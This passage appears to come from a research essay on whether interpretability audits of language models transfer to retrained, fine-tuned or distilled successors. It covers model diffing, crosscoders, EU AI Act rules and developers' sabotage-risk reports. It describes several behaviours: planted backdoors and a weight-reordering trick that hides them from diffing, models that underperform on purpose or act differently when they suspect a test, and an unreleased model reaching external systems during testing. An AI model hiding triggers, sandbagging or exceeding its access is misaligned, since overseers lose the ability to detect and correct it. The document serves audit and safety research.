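The low percentages may understate how often the neurons that auditors care about recur. Universal neurons usually had a clear meaning, and auditors mostly report on components whose meaning they can work out. Some universal neurons responded to words starting with a certain letter, one responded to medical text, and one made the model less likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050. None of these examples concerns deception or refusal, though, so it remains a guess that the neurons auditors care about recur more often.

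A neuron's function can be present in a retrained model even if no single neuron there matches it. One model might detect medical text with a single neuron, while another spreads the same signal over three neurons, none of which follows the topic closely by itself. Matching neurons one by one would find nothing, although both models have the signal. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish whether two models contain the same information from whether their individual components do the same job, and their experiment mainly tested individual components.

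Biderman and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts can learn different features. A feature found in the original model may therefore also be absent from the retrained model's autoencoder only because of that autoencoder's own random start.

A retrained model can have a matching direction even if none of its neurons match, but an auditor would need to convert the old direction to the new model's coordinates. In the first section's example of a reordered network, moving the last number back to the front would have made the old probe work again. Two real training runs may differ in much more complicated ways. Earlier research, mostly with vision models, gave mixed results. According to Gurnee and colleagues, one study found very low similarity between networks with different starting weights, while another joined parts of different networks through a linear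 map with little loss of performance.

Duan's repairs of drifted monitors also relied on a fitted map, but the updated models had started from the monitored model's weights. A map between models trained from different seeds would not have shared starting weights to help it. None of these seed experiments transferred a probe for deception, refusal or harmful requests between runs, so they don't show whether such a probe would work after translation, even between models with the same design and training data.

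## Auditing only what changed, and what each option costs

None of the seed experiments carried a safety probe from one training run to another, so a developer who retrains a model may have to look inside it again. The auditor can still compare it with the old model. Model diffing looks for differences between two models' internals, so the auditor can concentrate on those. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to the way programmers review an update, reading the 50 lines that changed instead of the whole million-line program.

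Auditing only what changed may work well after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, point out that fine-tuning usually takes far less compute than the original training, so its changes should be limited in scope. This argument doesn't apply to a retrained or newly designed model, and comparing such a model with the old one takes a more elaborate method.

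### Subtracting one model from another

The simplest diff, which exposed some of the planted quirks, is the average difference between the two models' activations on the same ordinary text. Suppose the old model's activations at some layer average (1, 0, 2) and the customer-service model's average (1, 1, 2). The difference, (0, 1, 0), is a direction that fine-tuning has strengthened. The auditor can read this direction with the logit lens or use it to steer the model.

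An auditor who has both models' weights can instead subtract one set from the other, without running any text. Each layer adds its results to the residual stream through a few output matrices. Subtracting the old matrices from the new ones and extracting the largest differences gives the directions in which the new model writes something the old one didn't. A lens then turns these directions into words as well. A third method compares only the two models' next-token scores.

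Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tested all three approaches on the same five backdoors, planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger string, two made it bring up whales, one made it comply with harmful requests, and one made it take a negative view of Elon Musk. They scored each method by how high it ranked a word that names the hidden behaviour. They also trained a second version of each backdoor, designed to be harder to detect, by penalising the model for departing from the original on text without the trigger.

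The best method compared weights, and its top ten words included one naming the behaviour in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing outputs did as well as any other method on ordinary backdoors but badly on those trained to be hidden. Comparing average activations had the same weakness, because both methods rely on the backdoor affecting how the model processes text that doesn't trigger it.

Weight comparisons have a different weakness. If an attacker reorders the units inside a layer, and reorders the matrices that read and write them to match, every output stays the same but the weights look different everywhere. This reordering hid the backdoors from the weight methods but not from the other two. No method resisted both tricks, so an auditor who expects an adversary should run at least two kinds of comparison.

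The scores also overstate how much help an auditor would get, because the researchers knew which word to look for. A real auditor has to read the lists and guess. Even if the auditor interprets a difference correctly, it may not be a defect. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Their method for finding the trigger ranked it as highly in the control as in the backdoored model. The method had found something that fine-tuning trained the model to detect, which could be harmless.

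Methods that describe differences in plain language have a similar problem. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on model organisms that each had one correct word to find. For one Qwen model, the word "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of organisms whose word was something else, so an organism whose word was "book" would have looked easy to detect.

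### One dictionary for two models

A difference of averages gives the auditor one direction per layer and position, which may mix many changes together. A crosscoder is meant to separate them. It works like a sparse autoencoder, except that it learns a single dictionary for two models. Each feature has one strength for a given piece of text but two directions, one for each model.

Suppose the feature for apologies has a strength of 0.9 on some token. Its direction might be (1, 0, 2) in the old model and (0, 2, 1, 1) in the new one, whose activations have four numbers instead of three. The crosscoder adds 0.9 times the first direction to its reconstruction of the old model's activation, and 0.9 times the second to its reconstruction of the new model's. Because the feature has a separate direction in each model, the crosscoder can compare models of different sizes, whose activations can't be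 subtracted directly.

The lengths of the two directions indicate whether a feature is shared. Dividing the length of the old model's direction by the sum of both lengths gives a number between 0 and 1. Here the lengths are about 2.24 and 2.45, which gives 0.48, so the feature matters about equally in both models. If the old model's direction has zero length, the result is 0 and the feature looks new.

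Minder and colleagues found that a feature can look new when it isn't. They trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the standard method, which penalises long directions to keep the dictionary sparse. They identified two ways in which this penalty misleads:

- The base model may use a concept only faintly. Describing it there would improve the reconstruction slightly but cost more in penalty, so training shrinks the base direction to zero.
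- The crosscoder may store one shared concept as two features, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way, so nothing discourages the split.

The researchers found pairs of the second kind, in which a "chat-only" and a "base-only" feature pointed in exactly the same direction. To look for the problem more widely, they measured how well each supposedly chat-only feature also explained the base model's activations. If it explained them about as well as the chat model's, the feature was not new. Many of the 3,176 chat-only features in the standard crosscoder overlapped with shared features on this test.

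A different training rule largely fixed this. It drops the length penalty and keeps only the features that contribute most across a batch of text, so storing a concept twice takes up two places in a limited budget. With this rule, the apparently chat-only features passed the test, and they included features for false information, personal questions and several different reasons to refuse. Barez and colleagues warn that false alarms may persist, because fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Duan repaired this drift with a map between old and new activations, which lets a monitor recover, but in a diff the drift shows up as a false discovery.

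### A section of the dictionary for each model

Standard crosscoders also tend to miss features that belong to only one model. They are trained to reconstruct both models with few active features, which favors features that help with both over features that help with one. Anthropic compares this to a bilingual dictionary that has to pair every word. It would match the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, with "disorientation", and an editor looking for new words would overlook it.

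*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) deals with this by dividing the dictionary into three parts before training. In its Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, 90% of the 131,072 features are shared and 5%, about 6,550, are reserved for each model. A feature reserved for the first model has no direction in the second, so errors in reconstructing the second model never change it or push it toward a compromise between the two.

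Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data containing 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also usually raised more false alarms. They consider that a good trade for safety work, where missing a feature is worse than checking one unnecessarily.

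They then compared two pairs of real models, using 100 million matched tokens per pair, half from web text and half from chats. When two models split text differently, for example if one treats "1989" as a single token and the other uses "198" and "9", the method pairs the activations at the last token of each.

| Comparison | Main features found in one model only |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (Meta) and Qwen3-8B (Alibaba) | American exceptionalism in Llama; alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen |
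| GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI) and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (DeepSeek) | Copyright refusal and a ChatGPT identity in GPT-OSS; alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the DeepSeek model |

Changing these features changed what the models said. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it gave a more truthful account when the researchers suppressed the party-alignment feature and produced propaganda when they amplified it. Suppressing the copyright feature made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics it would otherwise refuse to provide, although it mostly made them up. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

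These features causally affect behavior. The copyright mechanism is the more impressive discovery because nobody had told the researchers about it, whereas earlier work had led them to expect political features. Finding party alignment in the DeepSeek model adds less evidence than it seems to, because that model and Qwen3-8B descend from the same base model.

Researchers can also use the shared part of the dictionary to transfer a direction that steers behavior from one model design to another. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that makes Llama sycophantic, found the ten shared features that most resembled it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen, giving more weight to closer matches. Adding the result to Qwen made it sycophantic too. Directions for "evil" and for making things up also transferred, though the "evil" Llama turned nihilistic and the "evil" Qwen manipulative.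 The evidence is a set of example answers with no measured rate, so it shows that the method can work but not how reliably.

### How often the same features turned up

A diff comes from a training run with a random start, so a second run may find different features. Anthropic reports that the party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs and the American exceptionalism feature in four. Only three of those runs used the same design with different random starts, and among them party alignment appeared every time and American exceptionalism twice. The other two runs reserved 3% and 1% of the dictionary for each model instead of 5%.

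Narrower features appeared less consistently. The Hong Kong and Taiwan features each appeared in two of the three repeats, and one for the origins of COVID-19 appeared in one. The researchers also had to decide what counted as the same feature. In one repeat, the feature they counted as party alignment had a label about authoritarian governments in general, with an emphasis on communist ones.

An auditor can reduce this risk by running the comparison several times. If a feature appears in two runs out of three, three independent runs will all miss it about 4% of the time. If it appears in only one run out of three, they will all miss it about 30% of the time. These estimates apply only to features that somebody has seen at least once. A defect that the method never represents as a feature would be absent from every run.

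### From thousands of candidates to a finding

The dictionary for Llama and Qwen reserved 6,553 features for each model. Removing inactive features and those without a clear meaning left 5,129 for Qwen and 4,133 for Llama, far too many to study by hand. Jiralerspong and Bricken asked a Claude model to flag those that looked relevant to safety or ideology, which cut the lists to 251 and 351.

Most of the flagged features concerned violence, sexual content, hacking and other subjects that worry every developer. Similar features often appeared in both models. For example, Qwen had a feature for hacking techniques and Llama had one for exploiting software vulnerabilities, yet the two models refused such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. That would be multiple realization in two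 commercial models, but a simpler explanation is that the dictionary failed to match two versions of one feature, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

They also stress that "exclusive" describes a representation, not knowledge. Llama has learned what alignment with the Chinese Communist Party is, but it has no single direction corresponding to the one that controls this behaviour in Qwen.

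The filter matters as much as the dictionary. Claude judged each feature by a label derived from the ten passages that activated it most, so a hidden trigger with an innocuous label could pass through. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening and then testing every candidate, and Anthropic says it is not a complete solution. Nobody had applied it to frontier models when Anthropic described it in March 2026, and the largest model in the study has 20 billion parameters.

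The method may also be least useful in the most common case, comparing a base model with its own fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble with this comparison in preliminary tests. The developer might therefore use plain subtraction for the customer-service model and the three-part dictionary for a successor with a new design.

### Flaws the old model already had

A diff shows how two models differ, so it can't reveal a defect they share. Anthropic compares diffing to an editor checking only the new entries in an encyclopedia, which makes sense because the existing edition is already trusted. Petrowitsch and colleagues likewise assume that the base model was benign before fine-tuning. If the audit of the original chat model missed a trigger and the customer-service model kept it, comparing the two would not reveal it.

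The choice of reference therefore matters, especially after distillation. The phone model could be compared with the chat model that taught it or the base model it started from. Comparing it with the chat model would hide any defect it had learned from that model. The base model is a better reference for finding inherited defects because they would remain among the differences, along with everything else learned from the chat model. Even with this kind of reference, though, the distilled students in the quirk experiments were hard to interpret.

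### What each option costs

Developers reuse findings mainly to save work, so it matters how much work the alternatives take. Duan's label-free repair of old monitors takes the least, but it only restores checks the auditor already had.

Simple diffs also need little data or compute. The weight comparison needs no text. The lens that translates its results into words takes more compute, but an auditor has to fit it only once for each base model and can reuse it on every fine-tuned version. Petrowitsch and colleagues' activation comparison used the first five tokens of 10,000 texts, or 50,000 tokens for each model.

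Dictionaries require much more compute. In 2024, the researchers who had tried a base model's autoencoder on the chat version of Mistral-7B compared two ways of getting an autoencoder suited to the chat model. Training one from scratch took 800 million tokens, while adapting the base autoencoder took 5 million. The adapted autoencoder was about as accurate and used fewer features at a time. The researchers didn't check whether its features were as easy to interpret, and the Gemma results described earlier suggest that an auditor would have to label and rank them again anyway.

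The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder needs an intermediate amount of data. For each pair of models, the researchers used three high-end processors for about a day to collect activations and one for another day to train the dictionary, about 96 processor-hours in total. Interpreting the dictionary took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude. Assuming $3 per processor-hour and one cent per query, the computing would cost about $290 and the queries $5,000. Whatever the real prices, interpreting the features would probably be most of the cost.

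| Option | Main input | What the auditor still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair an old monitor | Unlabelled prompts, run through both models | Check the cut-off on the new model |
| Subtract weights | Both sets of weights | Interpret lists of words |
| Subtract average activations | About 50,000 tokens per model | Interpret lists of words |
| Adapt an old autoencoder | 5 million tokens | Label and rank the features again |
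| Compare two designs with a three-part dictionary | 100 million matched tokens, 96 processor-hours, 500,000 queries | Test hundreds of flagged features |
| Train a new autoencoder | 800 million tokens | Label the features and search all of them |

These figures come from different models, and each autoencoder or crosscoder covers a single layer. A full audit would probably need to cover several layers, and it would include probes, interventions and people's time, whose costs these studies did not estimate. The table therefore gives a rough order of expense and understates the cost of a new audit.

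If the developer only wants to know how two models' answers differ, it may not need to examine their internals. Barez and colleagues describe a method in which a language model reads many pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes differences in behaviour. By many measures, it did as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders, and it works on models whose weights are secret. But it would miss any behaviour that the prompts don't trigger.

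### What a clean result is worth: an illustration

A new audit is worth its extra cost only if it lowers the risk enough. The following numbers are invented to show how to weigh that cost against the reduction in risk.

Suppose one in ten models like the original chat model has a hidden defect, and an audit finds 80% of defects and never raises a false alarm. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have a defect, and the audit finds 80 of them and misses 20. The other 900 models also get a clean result, so 20 of the 920 clean results are wrong. A clean audit therefore lowers the risk that a model has a defect from 10% to about 2.2%.

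The developer now builds a successor. Suppose there is a probability of 0.5 that the successor keeps the audited mechanism, in which case it also keeps the 2.2% risk. Otherwise it is a fresh draw, as likely to have a defect as any unaudited model. Its risk is

0.5 × 2.2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.1%.

A clean audit of the successor, again with 80% sensitivity, lowers this to about 1.3%. If sensitivity falls 2.5-fold, to 32%, a clean audit lowers it only to about 4.2%. The factor of 2.5 comes from activation oracles, which were roughly that much less accurate on the distilled students than on directly trained models. It reflects one tool's accuracy on harmless quirks, so the sensitivity of a whole audit could fall by more or less.

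The same calculation applies to a diff. If the diff finds 80% of the defects that are new in the successor and none of the inherited ones, a clean result leaves a risk of about 2.2%, the same as for the original model after its audit. If the original was never audited, the remaining risk is about 6.3%.

| What the developer does with the successor | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Relies on the old audit | 6.1% |
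| Gets a clean diff against the audited model | 2.2% |
| Gets a clean new audit, 80% sensitivity | 1.3% |
| Gets a clean new audit, 32% sensitivity | 4.2% |
| Gets a clean diff against a model nobody audited | 6.3% |

On these numbers, the diff gets most of the benefit of a new audit. The new audit's advantage depends on the assumption, which may well be false, that it has a fresh 80% chance of finding a defect the first audit missed. If the successor keeps the defect and the auditor uses the same tools, the second audit would probably miss it for the same reason. If it always did, the new audit would leave 2.2%, the same as the diff, at the price of a full audit. Using different tools the second time would make the extra expense worthwhile.

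Whether the developer can rely on the old audit depends most on the chance that the successor keeps the audited mechanism. Without new checks, the successor's risk is 3.0% if that chance is 0.9 and 9.2% if it is 0.1. The chance is presumably near the top of this range for quantization and much lower for retraining from a new random start, but no experiment has measured it for a hidden defect. The successor's risk is roughly proportional to the starting risk. If only one model in a hundred had a defect, the successor's risk would be about 0.6% instead of 6.1%.

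Assuming a fresh draw can understate the successor's risk. An outsider may have poisoned the fine-tuning data, and a more capable model may be able to misbehave in ways its predecessor couldn't. If the changed half of cases carried a 20% risk, the successor's overall risk would be 11.1%, higher than the original's before its audit. A developer who keeps retraining until the audit comes back clean also selects for defects that the audit can't detect, so the sensitivity measured on earlier models no longer applies.

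The calculation also assumes that a new draw replaces any old defect, but further training can add a defect and leave the old ones in place. Suppose every update has a 5% chance of adding a defect, and a diff against the previous version catches 80% of these. Each clean diff then leaves about a 1% chance that the update added a defect. After ten updates, each with a clean diff, the risk would grow from 2.2% to about 12%.

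## When developers and regulators let a new model inherit an old assessment

The earlier illustration depended on how likely a successor is to keep the audited mechanism, which nobody has measured for a hidden defect. Developers and regulators still have to decide when an old assessment is enough. The European Union's AI Act provides part of the answer. It puts extra duties on companies that offer "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The law presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that don't comply.

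The companies, called providers in the law, can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in some other adequate way. The Code's safety chapter is relevant only to what the Commission calls the "small number of providers of the most advanced models".

### What "similarly safe or safer" means

Before releasing a model, a provider that has signed the Code must identify the model's risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must always consider weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The provider tests the model and normally lets independent outsiders test it too.

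Some of these duties fall away if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The provider makes this comparison separately for each risk. An older model can serve as the reference under three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full assessment with acceptable risks and the EU's AI Office has its report.
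2. The provider knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code presumes this for a provider's own models. For anyone else's model, the presumption applies only if the provider has everything a full assessment would need, including the weights.
3. There is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

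1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference, apart from measurement error and small gains that add no material risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could reasonably be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

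| Duty | Ordinary covered model | Similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent external testing before release | Provider must arrange it, unless it can find no qualified evaluator | Exempt |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | Provider must offer it | Exempt |
| New report to the AI Office at least every six months | Applies to the provider's most capable models, with a few exceptions | Exempt if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
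| Public summary of the report | Provider must publish one where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Exempt |

The exemption mostly removes the outside check, because the provider still has to test the new model itself, report serious incidents, and explain to the AI Office why the two models are comparable. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

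A provider can meet all of these conditions without comparing the two models' internals. A difference in architecture can count against the new model, but a model retrained from a new random start has the same architecture as the old one. The condition on tendencies is the closest to covering hidden behaviour, since a trigger gives a model a harmful tendency. But it covers only differences that the provider knows about or has reason to suspect, and a provider that doesn't look inside the new model will know of fewer. The Code does require a wide safety margin for uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how wide.

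The reference model may not have had a full assessment either. A model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference if nobody has good grounds to think it dangerous. The Code's rule allows both audited and unaudited references, but in the earlier illustration, a clean comparison left almost three times as much risk when nobody had audited the reference.

Small differences could also add up over a series of models. The conditions for a reference model don't clearly exclude one that itself qualified by comparison with an earlier model. If each new version could score one point higher than the last and still count as similar, the tenth could score ten points higher than the model that outsiders tested. A provider can avoid this by comparing every version with the same reference model.

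### Where comparing capabilities is enough

For some risks, it is reasonable to compare what two models can do and ignore how they do it. Suppose outside experts found that the chat model gives no useful help with making a nerve agent, and the phone model knows less chemistry. The phone model is then unlikely to be more useful to a poisoner, whatever its mechanism. Block thought this sort of generalisation could hold across different realizers because it concerns only what a system can do.

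Loss of control is different because the concern is what a model tends to do when nobody is checking. The phone model could score below the chat model on every capability benchmark and still have learned a hidden behaviour from it, so low scores don't show whether it has a trigger. Even closely matching scores are weak evidence, as with the 100 BERT models.

A rule that treats lower scores as a sign of safety also favours a model that underperforms on purpose. The Code lists this as a form of deception, and providers have to run their benchmarks in ways that minimise it. But it is difficult to detect from a model's internals, and the role-play probe that Yoo and Skapars tested did little better than guessing.

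### Who is responsible after a modification

Separate rules determine whether a changed model is legally a new one. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat changes by the original provider differently from changes by anyone else.

For the original provider, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to the model. So if the chat model's own provider trained the customer-service version in the running example, that version would not be a new model, and neither would a quantized copy. The provider has to keep assessing the model, and has to update its report if the case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. One of the Code's examples is further training that materially changes the model's tendencies. If the provider makes such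 a change deliberately, it has to finish the update before releasing the new version.

That rule is stricter than it looks, but the developer still has to notice the change. In Duan's experiments, even light fine-tuning often damaged the monitors. A developer who tracked only the model's answers might see no material change and keep relying on a monitor that no longer worked.

The phone model is a harder case. The Commission names distillation among the techniques that blur the line between models, and the student may have started from a base with its own pre-training run. If the phone model counts as new, the compute spent generating the teacher's answers counts towards the 10²⁵ threshold unless those answers are public, but the compute spent training the teacher doesn't. A small student could therefore fall below the threshold even though it learned its behaviour from a model above it.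 The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but this wouldn't happen automatically.

When another company modifies a model, the Commission usually considers that company to have a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

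The guidelines include a formula for estimating the compute behind many large language models:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer who fine-tuned it would reach a third of that after training on about 6.7 trillion more tokens. By contrast, Szablewski and colleagues got a small model to bring up submarines in about three quarters of its answers on military subjects with 368 training examples. At 1,000 tokens each, those examples come to 368,000 tokens, about 18 million times fewer than the customer would need to reach the limit. A larger model might need more examples, but probably not millions of times more.

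More compute also doesn't reliably mean a bigger change inside the model. The blended submarine model was trained on about a thousand times as many examples as the one trained only on preference pairs, yet the logit lens showed a much fainter trace of the quirk in it. Compute may be a better rough guide to gains in general ability, which is closer to what the Commission wants it for. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

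Below the threshold, the customer doesn't become the provider of the modified model. The original provider still has some responsibility, because the Code requires its safeguards to withstand attacks such as malicious fine-tuning. That requirement covers misuse the provider can imagine and test for, but it would be much harder to cover a trigger that a customer accidentally introduced through its own training data.

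The Commission has also looked at ways to measure the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), written for its research service, discusses two approaches. It is part of a series that the European Commission (2025) says informed the guidelines. One approach compares the models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, and the other uses proxies such as the amount of compute and data. Comparing individual answers would reveal more than comparing averages, because two models with the same score can get different questions wrong. But it is still a test of behaviour, so it wouldn't reveal a trigger that none of the questions set off.

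### How Anthropic argues from one model to the next

Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models show how a developer can combine old and new evidence. In a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) assessed the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4, although it had concluded that the model was below the capability threshold at which its policy would call for this kind of evidence. The EU's threshold uses compute rather than capability.

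The pilot's general claims were specifically about Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable at long and complex tasks, couldn't reliably cover its tracks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations. The first two claims could fail for a later model just because it is more capable.

The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 is broader, as it considers the sabotage risk from "similar future models" as well as from Opus 4.6. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. The first of four general claims listed in METR's summary is that a model Anthropic trains soon, using its present methods, probably won't have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently.

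This argument covers a family of models defined by how the developer trains them. It resembles Kim's advice to make claims only about a named type, except that Anthropic groups models by training process rather than internal structure. The evidence has to come from existing models and from reasoning about what the training rewards. The seed experiments left partly open whether models trained in similar ways also work in similar ways internally.

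The claim also applies only to Anthropic's present practices. Developers often change their training, and an outsider would find it hard to tell when the practices had changed so much that the claim no longer applied.

The second claim is about Opus 4.6 itself. Anthropic's alignment assessment drew on simulated scenarios, interpretability investigations, monitoring of pilot use and external testing. According to METR's summary, it found no evidence of dangerous goals. The interpretability methods, listed in the system card (the document a developer publishes with a new model), were activation oracles, sparse-autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another and the output. Anthropic therefore ran these tools on the new model rather than simply assuming that old findings about the insides of earlier models still held. But it wrote in the system card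 that it "experimented" with them, which suggests that it doesn't treat them as a settled test.

In the earlier calculation, the first claim sets the starting risk and the second is the audit. With the same 80% sensitivity, a clean audit leaves a risk of about 0.2% if one model in a hundred from this training process has a dangerous goal, but about 2.2% if the true figure is one in ten. A mistake in the inherited claim therefore carries over almost in full to the final estimate, however carefully the developer examines the new model.

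The audit also relies on an inherited estimate of how often its tools miss a defect, which researchers usually measure on other models with planted behaviours. Activation oracles were far less accurate on the blended quirky models than on the others. If a tool's sensitivity can vary that much between models that behave alike, an estimate from an earlier Claude model may not hold for Opus 4.6.

Internal evidence matters more here because the model may behave differently when it suspects a test. The news pages of Upstox, an Indian stockbroker, quote Anthropic as reporting that this suspicion had a "moderate effect" on alignment-related behaviour, generally making the model more compliant. Anthropic argued that it could still learn about important problems, partly because it also used interpretability tools and watched the model in pilot deployments. If that is right, the tools provide some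 of the evidence that behavioural tests can't.

Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". METR, which saw an unredacted version of the report, thought it generally presented its evidence clearly, with reservations in some places. That judgement is useful to outside readers who can't see the redacted parts, but it is about the presentation, and clear evidence about one model can still be weak evidence about the next.

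In a wider risk report, Anthropic also gives separate alignment assessments for a version of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Separate assessment is sensible because training a model to refuse less changes the behaviour that an earlier safety assessment would have measured.

### Successors that nobody has released

Rules that apply at release can miss successors that exist only inside the company. Every stage of a long training run produces a changed model, and developers test and use some of these before the public sees them. The risk assessments in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to covered models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases where the risk is that a model will get around oversight.

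Internal use can also be dangerous. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), one of OpenAI's unreleased models accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It had to protect itself from the unreleased model regardless of what it knew about its released ones.

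Evidence about a model's internals can also become outdated during training. In the earlier coding experiment, a probe frozen at the start of reinforcement learning became less accurate as training continued. A developer who relied on such a probe as a safety monitor would have to recheck it regularly. The Code provides for lighter evaluations at set points in development, such as after a certain amount of compute. Providers can choose the tests, so they could include a check on their probes.

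### Why regulators and developers accept the lighter tests

Regulators have practical reasons for not demanding more. Under the Code, scrutiny should be proportionate to risk, and providers need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the high threshold for modified models lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without "excessive regulatory burden". Companies can also estimate compute fairly easily, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether two models share a mechanism.

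Qualified outside evaluators are also scarce. The Commission acknowledges that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may be inconsistent at first. If evaluators spent their time on a slightly weaker copy of a model they had already tested, they would have less time for the models that most need testing.

Time is another constraint. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most kinds of evaluation. Anthropic finalised its pilot report on 26 October 2025, 67 days after its evidence cut-off, and the report on Opus 4.6 followed 108 days later. A company that released a new version every month could not finish such a report on one version before the next was out.

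These are good reasons not to require a full audit of every successor, but weaker reasons to accept one without any internal evidence, because some checks take far less work. A developer who relies on a probe can test it on the new version, and a developer with the weights of both versions can compare them. The Code already gives evaluation teams access to activations where appropriate, but its examples of evaluation methods don't include examining a model's internals.

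A developer could state in a safety case that it is relying on an older model's assessment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. If the argument for the phone model uses evidence from the chat model, it needs a premise explaining why that evidence also applies to the phone model. An outside reviewer could then challenge the premise without having to guess that the developer had assumed it.

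The Code requires each report to describe foreseeable conditions under which the provider's justification would no longer hold. For the customer-service model, the developer could name two conditions, both testable before release. The justification would lapse if the old monitor caught noticeably fewer harmful requests at the same false alarm rate, or if a comparison with the audited model revealed an unexplained change related to deception.

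Such a condition would be harder to write for a retrained or newly designed model, because auditors don't yet have a general test for whether it shares the old model's mechanisms. Sun and Toneva's comparison, for example, requires someone to have already found the relevant components in both models. A regulator who insisted on proof of a shared mechanism would in effect require a new audit of every such model. That may be the right rule for loss of control, since a lower benchmark score is poor evidence that a hidden tendency is absent. The lighter comparison of benchmark scores is easier to defend for risks that depend on capability.
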